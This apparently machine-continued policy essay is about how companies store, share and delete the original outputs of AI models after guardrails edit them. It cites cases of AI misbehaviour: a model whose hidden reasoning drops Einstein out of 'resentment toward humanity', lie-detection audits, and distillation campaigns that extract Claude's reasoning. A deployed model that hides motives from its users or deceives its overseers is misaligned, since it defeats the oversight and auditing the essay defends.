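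A developer can avoid much of this trouble by asking for a better original reply. When the researchers told the agents to answer the request first and define any name the client had not seen, the failure rate fell to 0.43. This achieved more than half of the improvement that rewriting did, with slightly fewer errors and omissions. The user then reads the original output, so there is no edit to record.

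### When the reader gets a summary

The main AI companies all keep their models' raw reasoning from customers. OpenAI gives safety as its reason in *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*. It supplies a summary only if the developer asks for one. According to *Gemini thinking*, Google always returns an encrypted version of the reasoning, but the readable summary may be empty.

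Developers objected when Google replaced raw reasoning with summaries, as VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind* reported. Logan Kilpatrick, a Google product manager, called the change "purely cosmetic" because the model performed the same. The change still affected developers who had been reading the reasoning to find out why an answer went wrong.

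Anthropic says that only the model that produced an encrypted copy of its reasoning, and certain other models, can read it, so a developer who stored one would need the AI company's help to learn anything from it. The duty to keep a usable original of the reasoning would therefore have to fall on the AI company. The developer can keep the answer and, if a user saw it, the summary of the reasoning.

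One rule in these systems resembles those for keeping records. On Anthropic's recent models, a request can fail if the developer has changed an earlier message that the model has since built on. OpenAI's newest models discard the reasoning that came after the changed message, but accept new material at the end of the conversation. A developer who finds a mistake in an old answer therefore does better to add a correction, as a hospital does when it amends a record, than to overwrite the answer.

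### Does the comparison with records hold?

There are two good reasons to treat AI answers like medical charts and police reports. People act on the text without seeing how it was written, and the company that edits it also controls the evidence of the edit. The second reason is stronger for AI than for medicine, because patients can at least inspect their charts.

The most serious objection is that a draft nobody received was never a record. Amendment rules protect wording that someone may have relied on, and no user relied on an answer that the software replaced before showing it. This is a good argument against applying those rules directly, but it does not rebut the reasoning behind California's police law, which requires police to keep the first draft so that others can tell who wrote what. The objection also does not hold for streaming modes that show text before checking it, such as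 the "audit mode" in LiteLLM's *Bedrock Guardrails*.

Storage volume is a weaker objection. The median reply in the study by Jiang and colleagues had 2,143 characters. A service that rewrote 100 million replies of that length a day would produce about 214 gigabytes of originals, or 78 terabytes a year, which would fit on four large hard drives. The work records are a bigger problem because they would add 12 terabytes a day if each had 120,000 characters, the most that the checker model read. Without them, an investigator could see that the second model changed 17 to 20 but couldn't tell which number was right.

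Some edits are meant to remove dangerous or private text, and storing the original partly defeats their purpose. AHIMA recommends a form of retraction that hides the old text but keeps it. This is reasonable when the text explains a decision, but harder to justify when it is a stranger's phone number that no user saw and nobody acted on.

The original may also be less accurate than the edit, particularly when the edit was meant to correct it, but this alone is not a reason to discard it. Elena Marsh's wrong penicillin entry was worth keeping because it explained a doctor's decision. An error that software caught before delivery doesn't explain anything that happened to the user, but keeping it helps the company measure how often the model makes such errors and check whether the correction step works. The company should label the original as replaced text so that nobody later mistakes it for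 the more authentic answer.

The case for keeping an original is therefore stronger when the edit could change what the reader does than when it only tidies the text or removes a private detail.

### Do developers store the text they override?

Some designs keep the overridden text on purpose. In Temporal's *Post-LLM guardrail with hard-rule overrides*, a model classifies users' posts as safe, in need of review, or blocked, and fixed rules can then override it. One sample post includes an email address. The model classifies the post as safe, but a rule blocks it, and the final entry gives the rule's reason, followed by the model's verdict and explanation in brackets. However, the sample code replaces the model's confidence score with the rule's, so a reviewer can see that the rule overrode the model but can't see the model's original score.

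AWS advises developers to log the original response, the findings, the rewriting prompt and the new response for each round of its rewriting loop, and to keep these logs in storage that reveals tampering. The Guardrails AI library returns the model's raw text with the checked version, but the developer must save both.

*LLM Guardrails and Content Safety*, an online handbook for engineers from Backend Engineering Essentials, gives the opposite advice about private data. It tells developers to log the type and number of private details found in a user's message, but not the details themselves or the original text. When a check finds an answer unsafe, the handbook's sample code sends the type of problem and a hash of the answer to a review queue.

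The hash in that code would be useless as evidence because it comes from Python's built-in `hash` function, which by default gives the same text a different value each time the program restarts. A company that wants to confirm months later that a text hasn't changed needs a function such as SHA-256.

Netresearch's design of July 18, 2026 stored the model's answer for reuse before the guardrail ran. A day later, the company reported that a password or similar secret in an answer could remain in that store for 24 hours, even though the user saw only the redacted text. It moved the guardrail ahead of the storage step, so the software now stores only redacted text and keeps no copy of a blocked answer. The incident is a strong argument against accidental copies, but it is less relevant to a deliberate archive with restricted access, which the company had not built.

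The advice to log originals conflicts with the advice to leave them out only when an answer contains private details. Many companies may never decide deliberately, because common logging tools don't record the text unless someone turns that feature on. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events*, part of a widely used logging standard, makes the event that records a model's inputs and outputs optional. Kong's *AI Azure Content Safety Policy* describes an optional setting that writes blocked answers to the log.

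### Four policies and three edits

In an invented example, a pharmacy uses a language model to write messages to customers, and software makes one edit to each of these three:

| Edit | Original output | Displayed version |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected dose | Take 50 mg of prednisone each morning. | Take 5 mg of prednisone each morning. |
| Spelling fix | Your refill will be ready tommorow. | Your refill will be ready tomorrow. |
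| Removed phone number | We will text 555-0187 when your order arrives. | We will text {PHONE} when your order arrives. |

A second model corrected the dose after comparing it with the prescription. The phone number belonged to a different customer. The pharmacy keeps every displayed version, and it is considering four policies for the originals. Under the last one, it would keep a hash of each original and an edit record that describes the change without quoting the old words. The table lists what the pharmacy could later prove:

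| Policy | Corrected dose | Spelling fix | Removed phone number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | The model wrote 50 mg and the second model changed it to 5 mg | Which letters changed | Which number the model included |
| Keep only changes of substance | The same, if the software recognizes the change as important | Nothing about the old wording | Which number it was, but only if the policy treats privacy edits as substance |
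| Keep a random sample plus flagged cases | How often the model gets doses wrong, and the old dose if this message was kept | How often the software fixes spelling | How often the filter removes numbers, and how often it does so wrongly |
| Keep only fingerprints and edit records | That the second model changed the dose, and when | That the software fixed a spelling mistake | That the guardrail removed a phone number, but not whose |

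Keeping everything is best for settling a dispute. If the customer becomes ill and the prescription says 50 mg, the pharmacy can show that the first model was right and the second was wrong. The phone number could matter too, because AWS warns that its privacy filter does not check the details a model passes to other software. If the model also gave 555-0187 to the texting program, the customer would see {PHONE} while a stranger received the notice about the order. The original message would help an investigator work out what happened. However, the pharmacy would also be storing many private details, nearly all of which nobody will ever need.

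Keeping only substantive changes avoids most of that clutter, but someone has to define "substantive". An edit's size is a bad guide, because correcting the dose meant deleting a single zero, a smaller change than fixing "tommorow". Labels can also mislead. If a spelling tool changes a misspelled "hydralazine", a blood pressure drug, to "hydroxyzine", an antihistamine, the change will be logged as a spelling fix. A safer rule would define a substantive change as any change to a number, a name, a negative, an instruction or a degree of certainty, and would keep the original in doubtful cases. The pharmacy would still decide which evidence against itself to keep, so an outsider should sometimes check the edits it classed as trivial.

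A random sample is better for measuring error rates than for settling one customer's complaint. Suppose the pharmacy sends a million messages a day and keeps the originals of a random 1%, whether or not software changed them. If reviewers find no wrong dose in the 10,000 messages those customers saw, they can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 3 in 10,000. That could still mean up to 300 wrong doses a day. If a customer complains about a message, there is a 1 in 100 chance that the sample includes its original.

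Flagging a message saves the original only if the pharmacy hasn't already deleted it. A guardrail can flag a message immediately, but a customer might not complain until a week later. The pharmacy also must not be able to choose a flattering sample. To prevent this, it could hold all the day's originals until midnight, lodge their hashes with an outside party, and then use a public random number to select which ones to keep.

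Anyone who has the random value mixed into the hash can still guess the missing words, even though fingerprints and edit records look like the most private choice. An auditor could try "1 mg", "2 mg" and so on until the hash matched at 50 mg, which would prove the old dose. The auditor could recover the phone number in the same way. If the pharmacy destroys the random value, the phone number is safe, but nobody can use the hash to confirm a copy of the original.

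Someone could guess the original wording and check it against the hash only if the edit was small. When a second model rewrites a whole reply, as in the study by Jiang and colleagues, nobody could guess the original, so the hash would be useful only if someone else, such as the model's supplier, still had the text. An edit record such as "rewritten for clarity" would not show whether the rewrite had removed a warning.

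A message may need more than one edit. If it contained both the wrong dose and the stranger's number, keeping the original to record the dose error would also keep the number. The pharmacy can avoid this by running the privacy filter first, storing the result, and then letting the second model edit it. The stored text would show 50 mg and {PHONE}. The log should label it as privacy-filtered text because it is not the original output. The pharmacy couldn't use this text to check the filter for mistakes, so it would also need a small, well-guarded sample of untouched originals.

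## Who should see which version?

The pharmacy's small sample of unedited originals is useful only if someone is allowed to read it, but anyone who reads it could leak the stranger's phone number. A company can offer levels of access between publishing an original and locking it away, and different readers need different levels.

### Four levels of access

In an invented example, a farmer named Lena Brandt asks a chatbot how to get rid of two old pesticides. The model tells her to take them to a hazardous waste site. It then explains how to make a poisonous gas from them and warns her never to store them side by side. A guardrail removes the explanation and also the warning, which is in the same passage. A person could have one of four levels of access to the original:

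| Level | What the person gets | What Brandt would get |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Notice | The fact that an edit took place | "A filter removed part of this answer." |
| 2. Explanation | The type of edit and the reason for it | "A safety filter removed a passage on dangerous combinations of chemicals." |
| 3. Supervised reading | A look at the original, with no copy to take away | The full answer on a screen in the company's office |
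| 4. Copy | The original to keep | The full answer by email |

Some products already offer the first level. When a safety system redacts part of a Claude model's reasoning, Anthropic can send the developer a separately labeled block of encrypted content. The developer can tell that text was redacted but can't read it.

The second level would help Brandt much more than the first, because it might prompt her to ask whether she can store the products together. It would take the company little extra work, since the edit record already contains the type and reason. However, an accurate explanation can still mislead. "Dangerous combinations" describes the passage correctly but doesn't tell Brandt that she has lost a warning. A very precise explanation would also help someone rephrase the question to get past the filter.

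### The people closest to the text

Users have to act on the edited text, so they are the first to suffer if an edit makes it worse. But an operator usually can't check who is asking. A poisoner could type Brandt's question word for word, and a filter would be pointless if every user could get the original by asking. Users therefore have a good claim to an explanation, but a weaker claim to the original text.

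Customers have a stronger claim to see the hidden text when it contains their own data. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) points out that a model may use personal information or passwords in reasoning that the customer receives only in encrypted form. The customer can't find and remove those details before storing or publishing a log.

The person a text describes may be the only one who can spot a false statement in it. Only Elena Marsh was likely to notice that the penicillin allergy was her brother's. European data protection law gives people a right to a copy of their personal data, which can include data in a stored draft. That right is limited when the text also describes someone else. One Irvine draft mentioned another patient's chemotherapy, and the hospital would have to remove that part before handing over a copy.

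A doctor or police officer who signs a text is responsible for every word, and may need the original to show that a mistake began with the software. But signers also have a stake in what a comparison of the two versions shows, so they should be able to read their own originals but not change or delete them. They don't need to see their colleagues' originals. Axon's evidence system is less strict and lets anyone with permission to generate reports download the originals.

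### The operator and the model's developer

The operator's staff need originals to test filters and investigate complaints, but few need them on any given day, and curious employees may be tempted to read private texts. Staff should therefore get access only for a specific task and lose it when the task is done. A technician repairing a hospital's scribe can usually work from a test recording without opening Marsh's draft.

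The model's developer has a narrower reason to see the original output, since it can't fix its model by studying a reply that another company's software rewrote. But the original may contain the operator's private data, which the developer might want for training. A developer investigating its own model also has a motive to blame the edit.

In *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, OpenAI tells operators of gpt-oss, a family of models that anyone can download and run, not to show the raw reasoning to end users, because it may contain harmful content or reveal the operator's instructions to the model. Operators themselves can use the raw reasoning for analysis and safety research.

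### What auditors need

Regulators and outside auditors can compare thousands of originals and find patterns that no single user would see. They can also check whether a model's private text agrees with the output people see. In an example from *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), a user asked for the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. The model's reasoning, which it had been told the user couldn't see, included a decision to exclude Einstein out of "personal resentment toward humanity".

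How much access an auditor needs depends on the question. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks, called probes, to carry out three kinds of audit. They varied the number of queries, the size of the probe and how much of the audited model's inner workings it could see:

| Question for the auditor | What helped most | Effect of seeing inside the model |
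|---|---|---|
| How differently does the model treat two groups? | More queries and a larger probe | Small |
| Did the developer pass off the answer to another question as the answer to this one? | Seeing inside the model | Without it, the probe could only guess |
| Is the model lying? | Seeing one internal layer | Large for the first layer, very small for the rest |

The second audit is closest to the problem of edited outputs. Goyal and colleagues used 1,500 small models that each gave a yes-or-no answer. They scored how well probes separated honest answers from swapped ones, with 0.5 meaning guessing and 1 meaning perfect separation. With only the final answers, the score stayed at about 0.5, however many queries the auditor made. Access to the model's raw score added 0.08 on average, the internal layer nearest the output added 0.06, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05.

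These were tiny models with five inputs each, and the auditors saw internal calculations, not stored originals. An auditor with an independent copy of a chatbot's original answer could compare it with the displayed one. But the result suggests that collecting more displayed versions is a poor way to catch a company that replaces originals with plausible substitutes. A large sample of displayed answers may be enough if the auditor only wants to know whether they treat two groups differently.

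More access can also bring little benefit. In the lie-detection audit, which covered four large language models, access to the first internal layer raised scores by 0.13 on average, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. Even with full access, the probes scored 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on but only 0.67 on new kinds.

Records can matter as much as the model itself, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that auditors should see incident reports, internal risk assessments and decision logs. To limit leaks, it suggests giving different auditors different parts of the work. That may mean nobody sees the whole problem, though *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) observes that no single party has a complete view even now. Internal teams know the technology best, while outside researchers and users often see behavior that doesn't show up in controlled tests.

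Someone may have the right to read an original but not to publish what it contains. In August 2026, three researchers, two of them employed by the evaluation group METR, spent six days on OpenAI's premises investigating the behavior of its agents. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers had seven agreed questions, could not query the main model involved and had to let OpenAI redact anything that wasn't public. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that, except where the report notes it, OpenAI redacted no additional information important to the conclusions. This is a useful safeguard because the public can't see what OpenAI removed and must rely on the investigators to say whether it mattered.

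Other evaluators may have less freedom. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) adds the companies' replies. Anthropic said that evaluators it has worked with before decide for themselves what to publish, but that it keeps a right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said that it usually removes only secret details and that reviewers can say when the cuts were large.

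A government auditor isn't necessarily more independent. The US Commerce Department's center for testing AI is meant to be independent, but its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

### Courts, researchers and the public

An opposing party in court has the best reason to want a full copy. Its expert may need to run tests on the text, and the side that edited it has a motive to describe the edit favorably. But the opposing party should get only relevant drafts. Marsh's lawyer would need the draft from her visit, not every draft the doctor produced that year. A judge can also allow only lawyers and experts to see the copy.

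Researchers need many originals to measure error rates, but they rarely need to know whom a text describes. The news organizations suing OpenAI accepted 20 million ChatGPT conversations with personal details removed. Researchers can usually use originals redacted in the same way, although the redaction may remove details that explain an error.

The public has an interest in knowing whether police and AI companies edit texts honestly. But a public right to individual originals would expose the people described in them, and the public often can't get even the final version. California exempts police narratives from public disclosure, according to EFF. The police in Campbell, California, require officers to disclose their use of Draft One in each report, but outsiders can't obtain the reports. When EFF requested AI-assisted reports from two agencies in Florida and Arizona, they found huge numbers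 of them, and EFF cut its request to ten reports after seeing the price. EFF then chose to black out details to protect people the police cameras had recorded.

For most purposes, totals would be more useful to the public than individual answers. The totals would cover how many answers an operator edited, under which rules, and how often an outside check found that an edit was wrong.

### Four grounds for withholding

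Another person's privacy is the strongest ground for withholding an original, and there is good evidence that originals contain private details that the displayed versions lack. *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026) tested models that had access to other people's protected records. In 3% to 49% of complete replies, depending on the model, protected information appeared in the reasoning but not in the final answer. Telling the models not to repeat personal data while reasoning made no significant difference. The privacy risk justifies removing a stranger's details before someone reads an original, but seldom justifies refusing the whole text. If the dispute is over the details themselves, such as whose phone number the pharmacy's model revealed, a supervised reading is better than a copy.

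The label *dangerous content* is a good reason to withhold the recipe for the gas from Brandt, but a poor reason to withhold the warning from her, and no reason to withhold the passage from a qualified inspector. Because the operator's own filter applies that label, someone else should sometimes check it.

A *trade secret* can deserve protection even from people with a fair complaint. In Bicakci's grant-scoring design, applicants never see the scoring guide, but an independent auditor or appeals board can check the signed record on a rejected applicant's behalf. That check doesn't show whether the score was fair. The case for secrecy is weaker when the secret is also evidence. Suppose the property company had told its second model to soften any mention of a defect. The company might call that instruction proprietary, but it would also explain why the tenant's letter understated the danger,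 so the company shouldn't have the final say on whether to treat it as a trade secret or as evidence. Reuters reports the same overlap at AI companies, where information that matters for judging a model's risk can also be valuable intellectual property.

*Legal privilege* protects confidential communications between lawyers and clients made to seek or give legal advice. If a law firm's model drafts advice for a client, the draft would probably have the same protection as the final letter. But sending an ordinary output to a lawyer after an accident doesn't make it privileged. The model's answer about the heater, for example, existed before anyone asked for legal advice.

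### Embarrassing originals and useful ones

Embarrassment alone should not be a reason to withhold an original output. An original is often embarrassing because it shows a fault that the edit hid, which is also why an auditor wants it. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) concludes that restricting access to documents on how an AI company governs itself makes audits superficial, while giving internal auditors full access poses only a modest risk to the company's reputation. Stored outputs raise privacy and safety problems that governance documents don't, but the argument about reputation applies to both.

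A better argument for hiding the original output from users is that doing so may preserve its value for monitoring, though this can look like an excuse for hiding embarrassing text. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) explained why the company would not show users the raw reasoning of its first reasoning model. OpenAI wanted to monitor that reasoning for signs of manipulation, so it did not want to train the model to make its reasoning comply with policy or please users. It also did not want users to see the untrained reasoning directly. If users could read everything, the company might feel pressure to make the reasoning look good, which would make it less useful as evidence.

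That is a sound reason to keep raw reasoning from users, but not from auditors, because monitoring requires someone to read it. The argument is also weaker for ordinary answers, because developers already train those to please users.

OpenAI also listed "competitive advantage" among its reasons, and rivals do want this material. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude and train their own models on them. DeepSeek prompted Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer. Moonshot later tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning.

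Those campaigns needed enormous volume. An inspector who reads 50 originals in a supervised room gives a competitor nothing comparable. A developer can therefore reasonably refuse to hand out originals in bulk, and can ask evaluators not to work for a rival at the same time, a condition Reuters says the companies have discussed. But refusing every supervised reading would be unreasonable. Developers have made exceptions before. In October 2025, Anthropic told customers who needed a model's full reasoning "in rare cases" to contact its sales team.

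Developers often give both safety and competition as reasons for withholding the original text. One way to separate the two is to ask whether a company would still withhold the text if its rivals already had it. Anyone, including a rival, can download OpenAI's gpt-oss models and read their reasoning, but OpenAI still advises against showing it to end users. The safety reason doesn't seem to be just a pretext for the commercial one, at least where users are concerned. Anthropic says its summaries prevent "misuse", which is broad enough to include both reasons.

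### Letting people read without losing control

Each time someone opens an original, the operator should log who opened it, when, for what purpose and with whose approval. The log should identify the text by number and not quote it. The log deters snooping only if someone reviews it, so a hospital could let patients see who has opened their drafts.

Two-person approval stops a lone employee from browsing. The operator can enforce it with mathematics as well as policy, using a method that Adi Shamir published in 1979. The operator encrypts the original and splits the key among three holders so that any two can recover it. As a toy example, suppose the key is 7. The operator picks a random slope, say 3, and draws this line:

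```
y = 7 + 3x
```

The hospital gets the point (1, 10), an outside custodian gets (2, 13) and a patients' representative gets (3, 16). Any two of them can draw the line through their points and follow it back to x = 0, where y is the key, 7. One holder alone can't work out the key, because every possible key has a line that passes through that holder's point. Real systems use very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps around like a clock. If one holder loses a share or refuses to cooperate, the other two can still open the archive.

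An independent custodian that stored every company's originals would attract thieves. Under this arrangement, the operator stores the encrypted text and the custodian holds only part of the key, so a thief who broke into the custodian's system would get nothing readable. The custodian must still be able to refuse the company that pays it, and encryption can't ensure that because it depends on contracts and funding.

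De-identification, or removing the details that identify a person, works well when the goal is to count errors, but badly when the story itself identifies the person, as a rare disease in a small town might.

### Proving that a part belongs to the whole

An operator can reveal some passages of an original and prove that they came from the sealed text. It uses a hash tree, with passages of one answer in place of log entries. Suppose the model's answer to Brandt has four passages, and the second contains both the recipe and the warning. Before the guardrail runs, the company combines each passage with its own secret random value, r, and hashes the result. It then joins the four hashes in pairs:

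```
leaf_i = H(r_i || passage_i)
top = H( H(leaf_1 || leaf_2) || H(leaf_3 || leaf_4) )
```

The company signs and anchors the top hash. Brandt already has passages 1, 3 and 4, which make up the answer she received. The company sends her the random values for those three passages and the hash of the second passage, leaf_2. Her phone calculates the top hash and compares it with the signed one. If they match, the company removed the second passage and changed nothing else. She can't test guesses about the missing passage because she doesn't have its random value, r_2.

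With this, Brandt could check how much the filter removed at the second level of access, rather than rely on a promise. She still wouldn't know that the passage contained a warning. If the company had hashed each sentence separately, it could release the warning with a proof and keep the recipe sealed. It could even hash each word, since the hashes needed to prove one word of a 300-word answer would take only 288 bytes.

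Very small pieces make it easier to mislead. A company could release only the last five words of "Never store them side by side" with a valid proof. The proof would show that another word came just before them, but not that it was "never". Whole sentences are safer, and the company should set the rule for dividing texts before any dispute. A neutral person should also read the complete original and confirm that the selection is fair.

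### Three cases

The table applies the four levels to three originals. The first is the AI draft with Marsh's wrong allergy, which the hospital has kept outside her chart. For the second, suppose Officer Tully arrested Cole in California and the agency kept the first draft, in which Cole says only "Yeah." The third is the chatbot's full answer to Brandt.

"Law" means that existing law settles the matter, and "part law" means that it does so only in some circumstances. "Judgment" means that the recommendation has no clear rule behind it. The last column gives the main objection to each row's recommendations.

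| Claimant | Clinical note | Arrest report | Chatbot answer | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User of the text | A later doctor: 2, judgment | The prosecutor: 4, part law | Brandt: 2, judgment | The explanation may omit what mattered; prosecutors get more to read |
| Person described | Marsh: 4, part law | Cole, before any charge: 2, judgment | Nobody | Marsh may take a rough draft for a medical finding; Cole may need the text to avoid a charge |
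| Signer | The doctor: 3, judgment | Tully: 3, judgment | Nobody | Rereading the draft could shape later testimony |
| Operator's staff | 3, judgment | 3, judgment | 3, judgment | Approving each reading delays urgent repairs |
| Model's developer | 3, without names, judgment | 3, part law | 4, judgment | It may play down its own model's faults |
| Regulators and auditors | 3, part law | 3, judgment | 3, judgment | Without copies, they depend on the operator's equipment and schedule |
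| Opposing party in court | 4, part law | 4, part law | 3, part law | An expert may need a copy to test the text |
| Researchers | 3, without names, judgment | 3, without names, judgment | 2, judgment | Missing details may hide the cause of an error |
| The public | Totals only, judgment | Totals only, part law | Totals only, judgment | The operator compiles the totals |

The law doesn't fully settle any cell in the table, because access rules rarely mention AI drafts. Marsh has a right to a copy if the draft is part of the designated record set. Health regulators can inspect a hospital's records when they investigate its compliance with HIPAA. California lets Axon access an agency's data to fix problems. Prosecutors must disclose evidence that favors the defendant, including evidence that only the police hold. Tully's first draft favors the defendant because it lacks the admission in the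 signed report. California's exemption from public disclosure covers police narratives, and an agency would probably apply it to drafts as well.

Supervised reading makes sense for the doctor who signed, even though they saw the draft while editing it, because after the signature the draft is evidence about their own work. Limiting auditors to supervised reading is more debatable. A regulator that suspects a company of altering originals should get a copy rather than have to read them on that company's computers.

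Circumstances can also move other claimants up a level. Suppose Brandt stores the pesticides side by side and the fumes injure her. Her lawyer would have good reason to read the whole passage under supervision. If the company had hashed each sentence of the answer separately, it could also give the lawyer a copy of the warning, with proof that the model wrote it, while keeping the recipe sealed.

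## How long should originals be kept, and can they be deleted?

If the company erases originals after six months and the fumes injure Brandt in the eighth month, Brandt's lawyer can't read the removed passage, even with a right to see it. Keeping every original forever would prevent this, but it would usually be illegal in Europe. The European Parliament and Council's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) covers information about any identifiable person, which can include what a model writes about them.

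### Four articles and a false sentence

Jonas Weber is the job applicant whose career break lost its explanation when a guardrail edited the model's assessment. Suppose the model had also written that Weber's last employer dismissed him for theft, which is false. A second model compared the assessment with the application and deleted the sentence before the recruiter read it, but the warehouse company stored the original output. Four articles of the GDPR affect what happens to it:

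| Article | Rule | Effect on the stored sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 5(1)(e), storage limitation | A company may keep data that identifies a person only for as long as its purpose requires | The company needs a purpose for keeping the sentence, and must erase it when that purpose ends |
| 15, access | A person can ask whether a company holds data about them, and get a copy | Weber can find out that the model called him a thief |
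| 16, correction | A person can have wrong data corrected and incomplete data completed | Weber can ask for a correction or an added statement |
| 17, erasure | A person can have data erased in some cases, such as when the company no longer needs it | Weber can ask the company to destroy the sentence |

None of these articles sets a specific retention period. In *How long should personal data be held to meet the obligations imposed*, Ireland's privacy regulator, the Data Protection Commission, advises companies to base the period on their purpose for holding the data and any other law that applies to them.

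The warehouse company has to decide why it is keeping the sentence. If it wants to answer a possible complaint about Weber's rejection, it can keep the sentence for as long as a complaint is likely. If it only wants to know how often the model invents things, it should erase the sentence once someone has counted the error. In *Case C-77/21* (2022), a company had copied customer data into a separate database to run tests and correct errors. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the company could not keep the copy for longer than the tests and corrections required. Originals stored for testing a filter are in much the same position.

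Article 17 has exceptions, and three of them could protect the sentence from erasure. According to the Data Protection Commission's *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)*, they cover data that a company needs for a legal duty, for legal claims or for research, but all three are narrower than they sound:

- **Legal duty.** In the wording reproduced by activeMind.legal, the duty must come from EU or member state law. A US court order like the one that made OpenAI preserve ChatGPT logs would not count. The AI Act's six-month minimum is EU law, but it covers logs of events, so it helps only if the text of an output is an event.
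- **Legal claims.** Once Weber has threatened to sue, the company plainly needs the sentence. It is much harder to argue that it needs the original assessment of every applicant in case one of them sues.
- **Research.** This exception applies only if erasure would make the research impossible or seriously impair it. Losing one text from a sample of 10,000 would not.

### Can a company keep a false statement as evidence?

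The sentence about theft is false as a statement about Weber, but it is an accurate record of what the model wrote. Article 5(1)(d) requires a company to take reasonable steps to erase or correct data that is inaccurate "having regard to the purposes for which they are processed". Whether the company must erase or correct the sentence may therefore depend on what it uses the sentence for.

The closest court ruling is about an exam. Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, failed an exam and asked for his script, which the accountants' institute refused to give him. In *Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the answers and the examiner's comments were Nowak's personal data, but that the right to correction did not let a candidate fix wrong answers afterward. Psihogiou explains in a commentary for the Greek group Homo Digitalis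 that the mistakes were evidence of what the candidate knew. The court gave a mix-up of two candidates' scripts as an example of a real inaccuracy. It also accepted that a candidate might be able to have the script destroyed after a certain time.

By this reasoning, the model's mistaken sentence is accurate as a record in a file labeled "model's assessment of applicant 4417, before editing", but inaccurate in a file of facts about Weber. The company should therefore keep the sentence where recruiters won't find it when they search for Weber's name.

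The comparison is weak because Nowak made the mistakes himself, and they revealed something true about him. Weber had no part in writing the sentence and would suffer if it leaked, while the company benefits from keeping it. Weber's claim to erasure is therefore stronger than Nowak's, but no published European decision settles it.

A pending complaint shows the same tension from the perspective of someone who wants an output deleted. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who has never faced a criminal charge, asked ChatGPT who he was, and it invented a story that he had murdered two of his sons. noyb (2025), a privacy group in Vienna, asked Norway's regulator to order OpenAI to delete the output and adjust its model. The complaint also quotes the answer in full, because nobody could judge the case without it. By then ChatGPT had begun searching the web and was less likely to repeat the story,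 so asking again would probably not have reproduced it.

noyb also asked the regulator to restrict OpenAI's use of Holmen's data during the investigation. Restriction, which Bird & Bird's *Right to erasure and right to restriction of processing* covers alongside erasure, is a useful middle course. Under Article 18, a person who disputes the accuracy of data can have a company store it and do almost nothing else with it while the company checks. A person can also demand this for data that they need for a legal claim, even if the company no longer needs it. Weber might well prefer that to erasure, since he can't sue over a sentence that no longer exists.

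A record can also be corrected without being overwritten. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026), from the joint board of Europe's privacy regulators, accept that a later entry canceling an earlier one can sometimes satisfy the right to correction, even though the earlier entry remains. This is similar to an amendment in a medical chart.

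Regulators have decided very little about chatbot errors so far. noyb records that the Irish regulator took over the Holmen complaint in June 2025, and Jansen's *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* says it was still handling the case in October 2026. Jansen also asks whether every invented statement about a person is personal data. That may depend on whether the statement reads as fact or fiction, and the sentence about Weber reads as fact.

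An earlier noyb complaint concerned a public figure whose birthday ChatGPT kept getting wrong. OpenAI refused to correct or erase the date, according to The Star's *OpenAI's ChatGPT targeted in Austrian privacy complaint* (2024). heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* reports that OpenAI said it could only block certain prompts.

Italy fined OpenAI €15 million for failings such as training ChatGPT without a proper legal basis, but a Rome court annulled the fine on March 18, 2026. The fine was the only final decision by a European privacy regulator about ChatGPT's launch, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* explains that the court considered only whether the Italian regulator had the power to act, so the ruling gives no guidance on false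 outputs.

### Deleting a text without breaking the log

Suppose Weber wins and the company has to erase the sentence. If the log itself contains the text, removing it will look like tampering. The company therefore has to plan for deletion before it makes the first entry. For each original output, its software picks a new encryption key, k, and a new long random value, r, and puts three things in three places:

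```
log:         H(r || text)
text store:  Encrypt(k, r || text)
key store:   k
```

To delete the original, the company destroys the key k and the encrypted text, which contains r, and leaves the log unchanged. Every later hash still verifies because the chain depends on the log entry, not on the text. Without k, any forgotten copy of the encrypted text is unreadable, including copies in old backups, which are hard to edit one item at a time.

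Several mistakes would defeat this design. If the software calculates each key from one master key, anyone with the master key can recreate the key that the company destroyed. The company should also keep backups of the key store only briefly, because the deletion isn't complete until the last copy of the key is gone. Other versions of the assessment may contain the same sentence, each under its own key, and the company must destroy those keys too. The log entry must not name Weber or quote the deleted words. It can identify him by a random number that a separate list links to his name, and the company can delete that line of the list too.

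The remaining entry still shows that the company recorded some text at 9:14 a.m., which model wrote it, and which model edited it next. The entry also keeps its place in the sequence, so the company can't remove a whole entry and claim it only deleted the text. But without r, the entry no longer proves what the text was.

Weber can avoid this loss by asking for a copy before the company erases its own. If the company gives him r along with the text, he can still prove later what the model wrote.

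The company should log the deletion as a new entry, with the date, the rule it followed and the person who approved it. An investigator could then tell a scheduled deletion from one that someone ordered the day after an accident. But the entry can't prove that no other copy exists.

### Is the leftover hash personal data?

The EDPB considers a hash of personal data to be personal data, even if the company mixed in a secret random value. Once the company has deleted that value, the hash "should not be linkable to the original data" if the value was random enough, nobody leaked it and the hash function remains secure. The hash is then meaningless by itself, but people can still use it to verify the rest of the chain.

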